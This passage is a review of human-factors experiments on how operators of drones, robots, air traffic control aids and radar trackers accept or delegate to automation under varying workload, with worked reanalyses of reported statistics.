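In *Identifying a Possible Function for Artificial Agent Adaptation*, Canzonetta and Miller (2019) used these data to design a four-part rule for an agent that acts sooner when ships arrive faster. They wanted a high score without leaving the player overloaded or idle. For each inter-arrival time, they looked for the agent delay with the highest predicted score that still had players drawing at least one route for every five ships and kept predicted workload within one standard deviation of the average.

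| Inter-arrival time | Agent response time |
|---|---|
| Below 1.485 s | 0 s |
| 1.485 s to below 2.206 s | 3.5327 × inter-arrival time − 5.2461 |
| 2.206 s to below 2.735 s | 2.5471 s |
| 2.735 s or more | 5.2807 × inter-arrival time − 11.8955 |

If ships arrive every 1.8 seconds, for example, the agent waits

3.5327 × 1.8 − 5.2461 ≈ 1.1 s

At 3.4 seconds between ships, the last line of the rule gives a delay of about 6.1 seconds.

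The formulas are more precise than the data behind them justify. The workload equation has four terms fitted to only nine averages, so its close fit is weak evidence that it would predict new games. When inter-arrival times exceeded 3 seconds, the calculation could not satisfy the limits, so Canzonetta and Miller extended the line from shorter times. The requirement that players stay involved is also weaker than it sounds. When ships arrive less than 1.485 seconds apart, the agent draws immediately, so players cannot draw any first routes and can meet the requirement only by making corrections.

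Canzonetta compared this adaptive agent with one that always waited 2.6 seconds. Thirty-two people played a fifteen-minute game with each agent. Within each game, the time between arrivals varied among 1.8 seconds (fast), 2.6 seconds (moderate) and 3.4 seconds (slow). Half the players first received an explanation of how the agents' timing worked.

Over the whole game, neither the score nor the total number of draws differed significantly between the agents. Players reported higher workload with the adaptive agent. There were, however, differences between the agents at the three arrival rates, where Canzonetta analysed scores as percentages of the maximum.

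| Inter-arrival time | Adaptive agent's delay | Draws per 100 ships, compared with the fixed agent | Score, compared with the fixed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 s | 1.1 s | 11 fewer | 7 percentage points higher |
| 2.6 s | 2.5 s | 7 more | No significant difference |
| 3.4 s | 6.1 s | 29 more | 4 percentage points lower |

The sizes of these differences are calculated from the mean squares in the thesis's statistical tests. When 32 people each play with both agents, the mean square for the comparison equals 16 times the squared difference between the agents' averages. At fast arrivals, the mean square for draws per ship was 0.205, so the difference was √(0.205 ÷ 16) ≈ 0.11 draws per ship, or about 11 per 100 ships.

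When objects arrived quickly, the quicker agent took over more of the work and the team scored higher. When they arrived slowly, the adaptive agent kept players more involved, but the team scored lower. Canzonetta and Miller had deliberately accepted a lower score in that condition to keep people in practice and alert, but they did not test whether players became better at noticing errors.

The fixed agent isolates the effect of taskload better, because its delay stayed the same while the arrival rate changed. A similar calculation suggests that players with this agent drew only about 10 more routes per 100 ships at slow arrivals than at fast ones. The difference was about 50 with the adaptive agent, so most of it came from the agent's changing delay. In a real control room with an adaptive system, records might show operators leaving much more to automation during busy periods, even if a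 heavier taskload had little effect on their choices.

An operator's behaviour at a given taskload may also depend partly on what the automation has recently done. When ships arrived at a moderate rate, the agents waited almost equally long, but players drew 7 more routes per 100 ships with the adaptive agent. Canzonetta suggests that this agent's slow responses earlier in the game had made players more active, and that they stayed more active when arrivals sped up. The effect was modest (p = 0.041) and may not be real.

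Explaining the agents did not have the expected benefit. Players who received the explanation scored about 3 percentage points lower than the others. They scored lower with both agents, and the three highest scores came from people who had received no explanation, so Canzonetta thinks the groups probably differed in skill. The explanation had no significant effect on workload or on draws per ship. Canzonetta reports that it made players more active with the adaptive agent at moderate arrivals, but the test for whether its effect depended on the agent and arrival rate was not significant (p = 0.24).

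Twenty-five of the 32 players preferred the fixed delay to the changing one, including ten who had scored higher with the adaptive agent. Many called the fixed agent "predictable" or "consistent". The explanation barely changed this preference. Twelve of the 16 players who received it preferred the fixed agent, compared with 13 of the 16 who did not receive it. Players who received the explanation knew that the adaptive agent would respond faster when ships arrived faster, but nothing on the screen showed how long it would wait for a particular ship.

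## Do operators accept more automated plans when they supervise more vehicles?

Experiments with simulated drones and ground robots have not shown whether people accept more automated plans when they supervise more vehicles. Two teams varied the number of vehicles and asked operators to approve proposed routes, but reported how quickly and how well the operators worked, not how often they approved the routes. Other researchers kept the fleet the same size and varied how often the software prompted operators to consider a new plan. At least a third of those operators ignored the timing of the prompts, but they could still have accepted every plan they looked at.

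The Space Navigator agent drew routes without requiring approval. In most drone and robot simulations, the software proposes a route or schedule, and the operator accepts, rejects or changes it.

### Three drones or five

In *Managing Multiple Uninhabited Aerial Vehicles* (Nelson, Lefebvre and Andre, 2004), 24 cadets at the US Air Force Academy supervised three simulated drones in one eight-minute trial and five in another. They used MIIIRO, a simulator from an Air Force laboratory. From time to time the software suggested a new route for a drone, which took effect only if the cadet accepted it. Cadets were to accept the new route unless it passed through a threat area or crossed another drone's route.

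They also had to identify unknown aircraft, pick out enemy tanks in the drones' photographs, respond to a warning light within 10 seconds and count symbols on the map.

| | Three drones | Five drones |
|---|---|---|
| Time to accept or reject a new route | 6.1 s | 7.7 s |
| Time to identify an unknown aircraft | 8.5 s | 11.9 s |
| Warning-light tasks completed correctly | 91% | 71% |
| Enemy tanks identified | 92% | 92% |

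The cadets found as many tanks with five drones as with three, but they missed more of the warning lights, which they had learned to prioritize fourth among their five tasks.

Cadets took 26% longer to decide on new routes with five drones. This may not mean that they were still checking routes before approving them. Approving routes without checking might have made decisions faster, but the average may also include time before the cadet noticed the proposal on screen. A cadet who takes 6 seconds to notice a proposal and approves it at once would have nearly the same decision time as one who notices it immediately and studies the map for 7 seconds.

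The simulator recorded more than 70 performance measures, and Nelson and colleagues analysed the four in the table. An acceptance rate would have been useful, but only alongside the share of proposals that cadets should have accepted, because that share probably falls as drones are added. Suppose a new route has a 5% chance of crossing the route of each other drone. Leaving threat areas aside, the share of acceptable proposals is

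three drones: 0.95² ≈ 90%

five drones: 0.95⁴ ≈ 81%

A cadet who followed the rule perfectly would accept fewer proposals with five drones. A cadet who accepted 90% in both trials would look consistent but would have approved at least 9 bad routes for every 100 proposed in the second trial. Because the rule determined the right answer to every proposal, the researchers could have counted both misuse and disuse.

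### Four robots or eight

In *RoboLeader*, Chen, Barnes and colleagues (2010) had 30 participants watch video from ground robots and search for 10 armed insurgents and 10 explosive devices. Everyone completed one scenario with four robots and another with eight, each lasting up to about half an hour. In both scenarios, six events, such as a blocked road or a report of a hostile area, made a robot's route unsuitable.

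Some participants had to notice these events and redraw the routes themselves. The others had RoboLeader, a software agent that proposed a new route, which they could accept or modify. Detection got worse in both groups with eight robots. The averages below are for the participants who had RoboLeader.

| | Four robots | Eight robots |
|---|---|---|
| Insurgents found, out of 10 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Explosive devices found, out of 10 | 8.4 | 7.0 |
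| Score on questions about the robots and the area | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Workload rating (NASA Task Load Index) | 61 | 67 |

Participants who had RoboLeader finished in 20.7 minutes on average, compared with 23.8 minutes for those without it, but RoboLeader did not significantly improve detection.

Chen and colleagues did not report how often people accepted or modified RoboLeader's proposed routes, though their design would suit a test of acceptance well. Both scenarios contained six events, so doubling the robots gave people more to watch without doubling the number of routes that needed repair. (RoboLeader could also suggest new routes for robots that finished early, so the number of proposals may have differed somewhat.) If half of the participants had RoboLeader, they answered about 90 proposals about these events at each robot count. If acceptance were near 80% and the answers were independent,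 comparing the two robot counts could detect a difference of about 12 percentage points, but not a small one.

They did report that people with RoboLeader enlarged the robots' small video images less often, which they described as complacency. This is weak evidence that people approved routes without checking them, because participants enlarged the videos to look for targets, not to inspect routes. Those with RoboLeader also found about as many targets as the others. Their missions were 13% shorter, so they had less time to enlarge videos.

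*The Effects of Level of Autonomy on Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-Robot Control* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2013) describes a later experiment in the series, which varied how much RoboLeader automated rather than the number of robots. More automation improved performance and reduced workload overall, although people with high spatial ability did worse at the highest level. Other RoboLeader experiments varied how much of its reasoning the agent displayed, which is more relevant to whether people accept wrong suggestions.

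### When the operator doesn't answer

In a 2002 experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, one person supervised one, two or four drones under manual control, management by consent or management by exception. Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), summarising the experiment in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*, write that management by consent led to clearly better performance than the other two modes. Rebensky, Carmody and colleagues (2022), in *Teammates Instead of Tools*, suggest that manual control gave operators no relief, while management by exception did not keep them involved enough.

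Operators performed better under consent, but they could have done so with a high or a low acceptance rate. They may have done better because they rejected bad proposals, or they may have accepted nearly every proposal but stayed better informed because they had to answer.

Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005) found a different result in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*. Operators supervised four drones that had to destroy a set of targets within a time limit. The researchers compared four levels of automated help under low and high tempos of replanning. At the highest level, management by exception, operators performed best on several measures, but their drones destroyed more friendly targets.

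Both effects could occur even if the operators' judgement was equally good at every level. Suppose the software proposes nine strikes on hostile targets and one on a friendly target. A busy operator correctly approves eight of the strikes on hostile targets but never examines the other two proposals, one of which is the strike on the friendly target.

| | Hostile targets destroyed | Friendly targets destroyed |
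|---|---|---|
| Management by consent | 8 | 0 |
| Management by exception | 9 | 1 |

The operator has made the same decisions in both cases, so a mistaken strike doesn't show that the operator looked at a wrong action and accepted it.

Operators in this simulation often failed to notice what needed their attention. Mitchell and colleagues divided the time that drones spent waiting into time when the operator was dealing with them, time when the operator was dealing with another drone, and time when the operator had not realised that they needed anything. The last of these accounted for most of the waiting. Operators may have overlooked some of the mistaken strikes in the same way.

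The number of drones stayed at four, so the experiment cannot show the effect of adding vehicles. The researchers' chart of mistaken strikes compares levels of automation only in the high-tempo session, so it doesn't show whether operators made these mistakes more often at one tempo than another.

Mitchell and colleagues also report how often requests were approved, but this rate does not measure whether operators accepted the automation. Operators could ask for a later arrival time at a target, and the simulation granted or refused the request. According to *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (Cummings and Mitchell, 2008), the chance of approval was nearly 100% for requests made 15 minutes ahead and fell to zero as the deadline approached. The approval rate therefore depends on how early operators asked.

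Operators performed worst with the second-highest level of automation, which predicted when they would be overloaded and suggested ways to reduce their workload. They responded by trying to improve the schedules of all four drones at once, when they only needed to fix the next few minutes, and the extra planning overwhelmed them. Advice meant to reduce workload can apparently increase it if people use the advice as a starting point for their own planning.

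### More frequent prompts for the same fleet

In a series of experiments at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the vehicles searched an area, tracked the targets they found and destroyed hostile ones. Operators identified targets, suggested places to search, answered messages and approved every weapon launch. *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* (Cummings, How and colleagues, 2011) describes how the operator and the software shared the planning. The operator chose which tasks belonged in the plan. The vehicles then bid for each task according to how much they could add to the plan's score, and the highest bidder got the task. Assigning ten tasks to four vehicles this way took less than a second.

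The software could therefore produce new plans far faster than anyone could review them. In *The Role of Human-Automation Consensus in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, Cummings, Clare and Hart (2010) limited the software to prompting the operator every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. If the software had a plan it rated better than the current one, a button turned green and a sound played. Pressing the button opened a display comparing the two plans, where the operator could accept, reject or try to modify the new one.

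Reviewing plans could take up much of an operator's time at the shorter intervals. The last column below assumes that the software always has a better plan to offer, the operator answers every prompt, and each review takes 10 seconds.

| Time between prompts | Prompts in 15 minutes | Time spent reviewing plans |
|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 30 | 33% |
| 45 s | 20 | 22% |
| 120 s | 7 or 8 | 8% |

According to Cummings and Mitchell, several studies found that performance drops significantly when operators are busy more than 70% of the time. On these assumptions, an operator with prompts every 30 seconds could spend only 37% of the session on everything else before reaching 70%. Cummings, Clare and Hart found that frequent prompts raised workload and lowered performance.

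### Operators who ignored the prompts

In *Assessing operator strategies for real-time replanning of multiple unmanned vehicles*, Clare, Maere and Cummings (2012) report that at least a third of the operators in the earlier experiment ignored the preset intervals. About 35% of participants said that the planner frustrated them. Operators who worked with the planner performed significantly better and had lower workload than those who ignored its requests.

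In these studies, "replanning" means opening the display that compares the new plan with the old one, whether or not the operator then accepts the new plan. Whether operators followed or ignored the prompts to replan reflected only whether they agreed with the software's timing. The experiment therefore does not show that people who accept more automated plans do better.

For example, suppose the prompts come every 120 seconds. Operator A opens the display at every prompt and rejects every plan. Operator B ignores the prompts, opens the display every 40 seconds and accepts every plan. By the timing measure, A is the consenter and B is the dissenter, even though only B accepted any plans.

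Some of the real dissenters may have resembled Operator B. Cummings, Clare and Hart concluded that people who ignored the prompts and imposed rapid replans increased their own workload and kept the vehicles from working at full capacity. These operators asked the planner for new plans more often than it prompted them to, which does not suggest that they distrusted it. They may have thought the planner was good but too slow to respond to events.

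The comparison also doesn't show that following the prompts caused the better performance. People with video game experience collaborated more with the planner, and they may also have been quicker at the rest of the job. Overloaded operators may have ignored prompts because they had already fallen behind. To separate these explanations, researchers could train randomly chosen operators to follow the prompts and compare them with others who choose their own timing.

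### Letting operators choose the interval

Clare and colleagues next gave 29 people, all of whom had used the simulation before, a dial for setting the time between prompts. Each person completed three 15-minute sessions, in which the prompts initially came every 30, 45 or 120 seconds. Participants could change the interval to anything from 1 to 360 seconds or switch the prompts off.

| Initial interval | Operators who never changed it | Mean interval over the session | Median interval over the session |
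|---|---|---|---|
| 30 s | 12 of 29 | 65 s | 30 s |
| 45 s | 13 of 29 | 70 s | 45 s |
| 120 s | 8 of 29 | 102 s | 93 s |

On average, operators who started with frequent prompts asked for fewer, and those who started with infrequent prompts asked for more. The medians show, however, that many people left the two shorter intervals unchanged. Clare and colleagues interpret the influence of the starting value as a framing effect, in which people judged other settings against their first one, but some operators may simply not have bothered to adjust the dial.

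The initial interval made no significant difference to how often people opened the plan display. If operators look at plans at their own pace, the share of prompts they follow will depend heavily on how many they receive. Someone who looks every 45 seconds can follow at most two-thirds of prompts that come every 30 seconds, but can follow every prompt that comes every 120 seconds and still take extra looks. Measured by the share of prompts followed, this person's acceptance falls as prompts become more frequent, even though their behaviour stays the same.

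The lack of a significant difference is not strong evidence that the pace stayed the same. The statistical tests treated the 87 sessions as if they came from 87 people, although each person contributed three. The tests therefore did not compare each operator's own results across the three starting intervals, which made them more likely to miss a real difference.

Workload also did not differ significantly between the three starting intervals, whether measured by ratings or by the percentage of time operators were busy. With fixed prompts, shorter intervals had raised workload. This contrast suggests that operators used the dial to protect themselves from overload, although it comes from comparing two separate experiments.

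Operators still found the fewest targets and tracked them for the least time when the prompts started at 30 seconds. If they opened the display equally often in all three conditions, the time spent on reviews probably wasn't the cause. The alerts may have interrupted their other work even when they did not respond. Differences between the scenarios could also have contributed, particularly if each starting interval always came with the same scenario.

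In what appears to be the same experiment, Maere, Clare and Cummings found in *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that more replanning led to more destroyed targets but poorer tracking. Whether it is a mistake to rarely look at new plans therefore depends partly on which result matters more.

Clare and colleagues also argue that people were more likely to follow prompts when they could set the interval themselves. They cite a correlation of 0.325 between the interval operators set and the interval at which they looked at plans. The relationship is real but weak, with a squared correlation of only about 0.11. The calculation also leaves out 10 sessions in which operators switched the prompts off at some point, and those operators had disagreed with the prompting most clearly.

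Rebensky and colleagues made a similar exclusion when they compared manual control, advice, consent and veto (their term for management by exception). They removed six people whose trust ratings, or number of pictures taken manually, were at least two standard deviations from the average. They counted manual pictures as a sign of distrust, so this step may have removed people who habitually took pictures themselves instead of leaving the task to the automation. Such exclusions make averages more stable, but they also make habitual disagreement with automation look rarer than it is.

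### Why extra prompts differ from extra vehicles

Adding vehicles usually gives an operator more separate things to attend to. Cummings and Mitchell use neglect time, waiting time and interaction time to estimate an upper limit on how many vehicles one person can control. Neglect time is how long a vehicle can run before it needs attention, waiting time is how long it then waits for the operator to begin, and interaction time is how long the operator spends on it.

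maximum vehicles = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

If a drone can run on its own for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one person can control 60 ÷ 15 + 1 = 5 drones, provided that none has to wait. If each drone also waits 15 seconds, the limit falls to 60 ÷ (15 + 15) + 1 = 3. In the four-drone simulation, accounting for waiting reduced the estimated limit by up to 67%. Under management by exception, the reduction was 36%, because operators still failed to notice drones that needed them.

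In the prompting experiments, each plan covered the whole fleet. Doubling the fleet would have made each plan harder to check and given the operator more vehicles to watch, but it would not have doubled the number of prompts. Halving the time between prompts would have doubled the number of plans to review without making any of them more complicated.

Operators also lose less by ignoring a prompt when the next one is only 30 seconds away. Less has changed since the last plan, and the vehicles keep following the plan the operator last approved, swapping tasks among themselves if necessary. In Space Navigator, by contrast, a ship without a route drifts until someone gives it one. People may therefore ignore more prompts when prompts arrive more often, for a sensible reason that would not apply if they had more vehicles instead.

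The load from each extra vehicle also depends on the operator's job. Porat and colleagues found that an experienced operator could monitor the health and status of up to 15 drones with the help of automation, but could control the missions and cameras of only about three.

In these experiments, the evidence on agreement with the software comes from changes in tempo rather than in the number of vehicles, and it covers when people looked at plans, not whether they accepted them. An experiment could separate the effects of tempo and fleet size by having the same people supervise four and eight vehicles, with prompts every 30 and 120 seconds at each fleet size. The researchers would record whether the operator opened each plan and then whether they accepted, changed or rejected it. If people opened a smaller share of plans at the faster tempo but accepted the same share of those they opened,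 they would be rationing their attention. If they accepted a larger share of opened plans when supervising eight vehicles, and after shorter inspections, that would be much better evidence that supervising more vehicles makes people more willing to accept what the software proposes.

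## Does heavier traffic make air traffic controllers and radar operators accept more advice?

In one experiment, professional air traffic controllers accepted 75% of automated suggestions in heavy traffic and 57% in light traffic. However, the suggestions concerned different problems in heavy and light traffic, so the amount of traffic may not explain the difference. People tracking targets on a simulated tactical display also handed slightly more of them to an automatic tracker when they had eight targets instead of six, but that difference could easily be due to chance. Both studies recorded what operators accepted or delegated, which the drone experiments mostly did not.

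### Advice copied from the controllers themselves

In air traffic control, a conflict is a pair of aircraft on course to pass too close to each other. Controllers resolve conflicts by changing an aircraft's heading, speed or height. Software can suggest resolutions, but controllers have often refused to use it. Westin's doctoral thesis, *Strategic Conformance* (2017), investigates whether controllers would be more willing to use the software if it solved conflicts as they do. The thesis includes an experiment that Hilburn, Westin and Borst also reported in a 2014 journal article.

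Sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland first worked by hand through two-minute simulated scenarios, each containing one planned conflict. In the fourth week of the study, they repeated the scenarios with suggestions for resolving each planned conflict. The suggestions were presented as coming from an automated aid, but they were replays of controllers' solutions. Half were the controller's own earlier solutions, and half were a colleague's, which were different but safe. The researchers had rotated the map and renamed the exit points, and the controllers reported afterwards that they had not recognised their own work.

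The aid selected an aircraft, displayed a new heading, speed or both, and gave the controller 15 seconds to accept or reject the change. A controller who rejected it still had to resolve the conflict. The researchers told the controllers that the advice would always work but might not be the best available, and encouraged them to look for solutions they preferred. Because all the advice was safe, the experiment could not show whether busy controllers accept more mistakes.

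If a controller didn't answer the advice in time, it lapsed in some runs (management by consent) and took effect in others (management by exception). The difference hardly mattered here because the controllers seldom let the time run out, and the researchers combined the two schemes.

### Acceptance in light and heavy traffic

The experiment had two light-traffic scenarios, with 3 to 7 and 6 to 8 aircraft in the sector, and two heavy-traffic scenarios, with 8 to 11 and 10 to 14. The researchers called this variable "complexity", but they varied it by changing the number of aircraft. Since the sector was always 50 nautical miles square and every aircraft flew at the same height, adding aircraft also made the traffic denser. Navia and colleagues, by contrast, varied the number of aircraft and the complexity of the airspace separately.

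The controllers accepted 337 of 512 suggestions, or 66%. (The thesis describes only 16 runs with advice per controller, which would make 256 suggestions, but the percentages fit the larger total.)

| Suggestions | Accepted |
|---|---|
| In light traffic | 57.0% |
| In heavy traffic | 74.6% |
| Replaying a colleague's solution | 56.6% |
| Replaying the controller's own solution | 75.0% |

Traffic made about as much difference as whose solution it was. The gap of 17.6 percentage points between light and heavy traffic is statistically significant (p = 0.004). Its standard error follows from the F statistic of 11.14 that the thesis reports:

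17.6 ÷ √11.14 ≈ 5.3 percentage points

With 16 controllers, that gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 6 to 29 points.

This interval allows for differences between controllers but not between conflicts. Each of the four scenarios had its own conflict, and Westin acknowledges that the conflicts' geometry favoured some solutions over others. If the two heavy-traffic conflicts had more obvious solutions, controllers would have accepted more advice there regardless of traffic. Even if traffic had no effect and advice was simply easier to accept for some conflicts than for others, the two easiest of the four conflicts would both fall in heavy traffic by chance one time in six.

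Crowding may also make the same advice more attractive. Each additional aircraft can rule out some headings, so a controller in heavy traffic may have fewer alternatives to the safe solution already on the screen. On the display, a ring around the selected aircraft showed in red and yellow which headings would lead to a conflict. A controller who sees few clear stretches on the ring has less reason to look for a better turn. Researchers could test this by placing the same conflict in a quiet sector and a busy one, with the extra aircraft too far away to restrict the solution.

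Westin suggests instead that controllers under time pressure did not fully evaluate the advice. They did respond slightly faster in heavy traffic, in 5.1 seconds on average compared with 5.7 in light traffic, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.059). But accepting a suggestion took 4.7 seconds on average and rejecting one took 6.9. Controllers who accept more often will therefore have a lower average response time even if they consider each suggestion as carefully as before:

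light traffic: 0.570 × 4.7 + 0.430 × 6.9 ≈ 5.65 s

heavy traffic: 0.746 × 4.7 + 0.254 × 6.9 ≈ 5.26 s

The change in the mix of answers accounts for about 0.4 of the 0.6 seconds, so there is little sign of hastier evaluation. The interviews support Westin's interpretation better. Several controllers said that under high workload they tended to feel driven by the display, become reactive and cut short their assessment of conflicts.

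### Did traffic change the effect of similarity?

According to Westin, controllers' preference for their own solutions over their colleagues' was slightly stronger in heavy traffic, but the thesis reports no significant interaction between traffic and similarity. The acceptance rates therefore give no sign that busy controllers stopped examining the advice altogether. If they had, they would have accepted both kinds of solution equally often.

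The controllers also rated their agreement with each suggestion after the scenario ended, and these ratings show the opposite pattern. The table gives them in standard deviations above or below the average.

| | Own solution | Colleague's solution | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light traffic | 0.15 | −0.46 | 0.61 |
| Heavy traffic | 0.32 | −0.01 | 0.33 |

The gap in agreement was about half as large in heavy traffic, mainly because controllers objected less to their colleagues' solutions, but this interaction was not significant either (p = 0.095). The experiment had 16 controllers and its two measures gave conflicting results, so it does not settle whether traffic moderates the effect.

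Later experiments cast some doubt on the effect of similarity itself. *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, by Westin, Borst and Hilburn, examined why the Shannon controllers had rejected a quarter of their own solutions. Nine trainees accepted 14 of 18 suggestions based on their own solutions and 12 of 18 based on a colleague's. Five experienced controllers accepted 19 of 20, whether the researchers attributed the advice to a person or to a computer. Some said they had accepted advice they disagreed with. Professionals may therefore accept nearly all advice even without an increase in traffic.

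The study also found that people did not always solve the same conflict the same way. A controller shown a replay of their own solution from three weeks earlier might now choose a different one, which could explain many of the rejections at Shannon.

In Westin, Borst and colleagues' *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden received advice from machine-learning models. Some advice imitated the individual controller, some imitated the group, and some was designed to keep aircraft safely apart with the smallest detour. Controllers agreed most with this last kind, which ignored their preferences, in one Italian scenario and least in one Swedish scenario. The researchers attribute the inconsistency partly to the personal models being trained on only six solutions per conflict.

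These controllers could also accept a suggestion and change the heading by a few degrees. At Shannon, a controller who wanted almost the same turn had to accept the suggestion unchanged or reject it and start again. Starting again is harder when other aircraft need attention, so part of the rise in acceptance may come from suggestions that controllers would have adjusted if they could.

None of this later work varied the traffic. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) did examine traffic complexity, but with the same 16 controllers, so it is not a replication.

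### Advice triggered by the controller's own decisions

Some designers want software to offer advice only when controllers need it. *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages* (Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues, 2002) describes a 1997 experiment by Hilburn and colleagues in which a planning aid for arriving aircraft came on only in heavy traffic. Controllers' mental workload increased less than when the aid was always on or always off. But an aid that appears only in heavy traffic cannot show whether traffic affects acceptance, because controllers get no advice when traffic is light.

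IJtsma, Borst and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of a Decision-Based Invocation Strategy for Adaptive Support*, used a different trigger for the software's help. A hurried controller may resolve one conflict with a turn that creates others, and the software was meant to step in before such decisions led to a peak in workload. After every command, it counted the pairs of aircraft that would come within 5 nautical miles of each other in the next five minutes. It then compared this count with those for four simple alternatives, turning either aircraft in the conflict left or right. If the controller's command had increased the count by more than the best alternative would have, the software recorded a "self-complicating" decision.

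For example, suppose a controller's turn resolves the only conflict but creates two new ones. The software records the decision as self-complicating if turning the other aircraft would have left no conflicts, but not if all four alternatives would also have left two.

The software began to offer advice after one, two or three such decisions, depending on the condition, and continued for 30 seconds. Participants had 15 seconds to accept or reject each suggestion. If they did neither, it took effect automatically. Eighteen students and staff from Delft University of Technology tried all three thresholds and a manual condition without advice. The researchers left out two people who performed much worse than the others.

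With the most sensitive trigger, the software offered advice 24% of the time. Participants created significantly fewer new conflicts than under manual control, gave fewer heading commands and set off fewer conflict alerts. Their workload ratings did not change significantly. Mental demand was slightly lower with the two more sensitive triggers, but participants reported more effort and frustration. The frustration came largely from advice that interrupted their plans. Some had knowingly put two aircraft on conflicting courses, intending to turn one later, but the software treated every command as final.

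Participants accepted about 85% of the suggestions. According to the paper's abstract, more support decreased acceptance. However, neither the share of suggestions accepted nor the ratings of the system differed significantly between thresholds.

Every condition used the same traffic, averaging about 11 aircraft in the sector, so the 85% is not evidence about taskload. Comparing busy and quiet moments within a run would not isolate the effect of taskload either, because advice appeared only after participants had complicated the traffic, much as the prompts in the study by Ranes and colleagues appeared only after performance dropped. People might accept more advice at such moments because they are busy, or because they have just seen their own solution go wrong.

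### Handing targets to an automatic tracker

Operators of radar and other sensors must match new signals to known targets. In McFadden, Giesbrecht and Gula's *Use of an automatic tracker as a function of its reliability* (1998), participants received a new set of signals every 40 seconds, including about six false ones. They could update each target's position themselves or assign the target to a tracker, which looked for a matching signal near the last known position. If the tracker lost a target, the participant could find it and assign it again. Participants delegated by deliberately assigning a target, whereas players in Space Navigator delegated by leaving a ship alone.

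In the first experiment, eight people, five of them military personnel, had to track eight targets at a time. Without a working tracker, they followed 66% of the targets. The researchers then set the tracker so that it could correctly follow about 53%, 70% or 78% of the targets if it handled all of them. Participants used it more as it became more reliable, and together they and the tracker followed 80%, 89% and 92% of the targets, respectively.

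Four of the eight participants assigned fewer targets than the tracker could have handled. The other four, who had done worse without the tracker, kept reassigning targets that it had lost. Eight targets are a heavier load for someone who can manage only four than for someone who can manage six, so this difference fits the idea that people delegate more when overloaded. But the researchers did not assign people to be skilled or unskilled, and less skilled participants may also have been worse at judging which targets the tracker could follow.

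The second experiment tested the number of targets directly. Twenty people, only two of them military, had either six or eight targets, and each person used two trackers, one 89% reliable and the other 60%. The table shows the share of targets they gave to each tracker, averaged over both tracker orders.

| | Six targets | Eight targets |
|---|---|---|
| Less reliable tracker | 78.7% | 83.5% |
| More reliable tracker | 87.0% | 96.4% |
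| Average | 82.8% | 89.9% |

People with eight targets delegated 7.1 percentage points more, which was not a significant difference. The reported F statistic of 1.73 implies a 95% confidence interval of

7.1 ± 2.04 × (7.1 ÷ √1.73) ≈ −4 to 18 percentage points

The experiment is therefore compatible with either no effect or one as large as at Shannon. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the test treated each person's results with the two trackers as if they came from different people.

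The choice of six and eight targets also made an effect hard to find. In pilot tests, most people could update about six targets by hand in 40 seconds when false signals were present, so six was already a full load and eight was more than most could manage. A group with three targets would have shown whether people delegate less when they can comfortably do the work themselves. People with eight targets and the better tracker already delegated 96% of their targets to it, so they could hardly have delegated more.

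People delegated more than they had to. On average, they made their last move about 12 to 15 seconds into each 40-second period with the more reliable tracker, and 25 to 29 seconds in with the less reliable one. They had time to follow some targets by hand but mostly left them to the tracker. McFadden and colleagues think people delegated this much partly because they could always take a target back, but had little direct evidence for this.

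On average, people with more targets did not appear to pay less attention to reliability. The more reliable tracker received 8 percentage points more of the targets when there were six and 13 points more when there were eight. But individuals varied too much for this to mean much. Seventeen of the 20 participants used both trackers about equally, and the averages changed mainly because the other three changed their behaviour sharply.

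### Errors that the tracker's users missed

When two targets passed close together, the tracker sometimes attached one target's signal to the other. Participants in the first experiment could spot such a swap from a strange bend in a target's path or a drop in the tracker's displayed score. They usually had time to check when the tracker was moderately or highly reliable. Those who relied on the tracker most still left more of these errors uncorrected. The percentages below are for the most reliable setting.

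| Targets that the tracker matched wrongly | Lower-use group | Higher-use group |
|---|---|---|
| All scenarios | 1.2% | 4.3% |
| Scenario with the most close passes | 2.3% | 10.9% |

This gap more likely arose because people failed to notice the tracker's errors than because they gave it more targets and so more chances to go wrong. The extra targets would explain the gap only if people had delegated about four times as much, and each swap they left uncorrected counted as an error again at every update. However, each group had only four people, and participants' own choices determined which group they were in.

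These errors show a drawback of heavy delegation, but not whether a higher taskload makes it worse. Everyone in the first experiment had eight targets. The second experiment varied the number, but the researchers designed its scenarios to keep targets apart, and the tracker made very few wrong matches.

### Deceptive data in a command centre

Automation that is working correctly can also give bad advice if someone has tampered with its data. Biros, Daly and Gunsch (2004) studied task load, trust and deceptive data in a simulated command centre and found that people relied more on automation when their workload was higher. Daly's master's thesis at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, *Task Load and Automation Use in an Uncertain Environment* (2002), appears to cover the same research. Biros chaired the thesis committee and Gunsch sat on it, so the two publications are probably one piece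 of evidence.

The finding is in the same direction as the Shannon result, but greater reliance is riskier when some of the data are false. Suppose 80 of 100 automated reports are sound and 20 are false, and higher taskload makes people accept more of them. The invented figures below show two ways overall acceptance could rise from 60% to 72%.

| | Sound reports accepted | False reports accepted |
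|---|---|---|
| Low taskload | 54 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
| High taskload, extra acceptance mostly of sound reports | 65 of 80 | 7 of 20 |
| High taskload, extra acceptance mostly of false reports | 56 of 80 | 16 of 20 |

In the second row, busier operators use the automation better and are only slightly more likely to be misled. In the third row, they accept more than twice as many false reports as before, with almost no benefit.

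## Does load affect switching automation on differently from agreeing to its prompts?

In an experiment with military aviators, workload ratings were higher where the aviators followed prompts to switch automation on than where they did not. The researchers reported no such link for automation the aviators switched on unprompted. This contrast does not establish that load affects the two behaviours differently, because the researchers did not test the difference and prompts appeared only after performance had slipped. Most other experiments on voluntary handovers kept the load constant, so they are better evidence of why people hand work over than of how load affects that choice.

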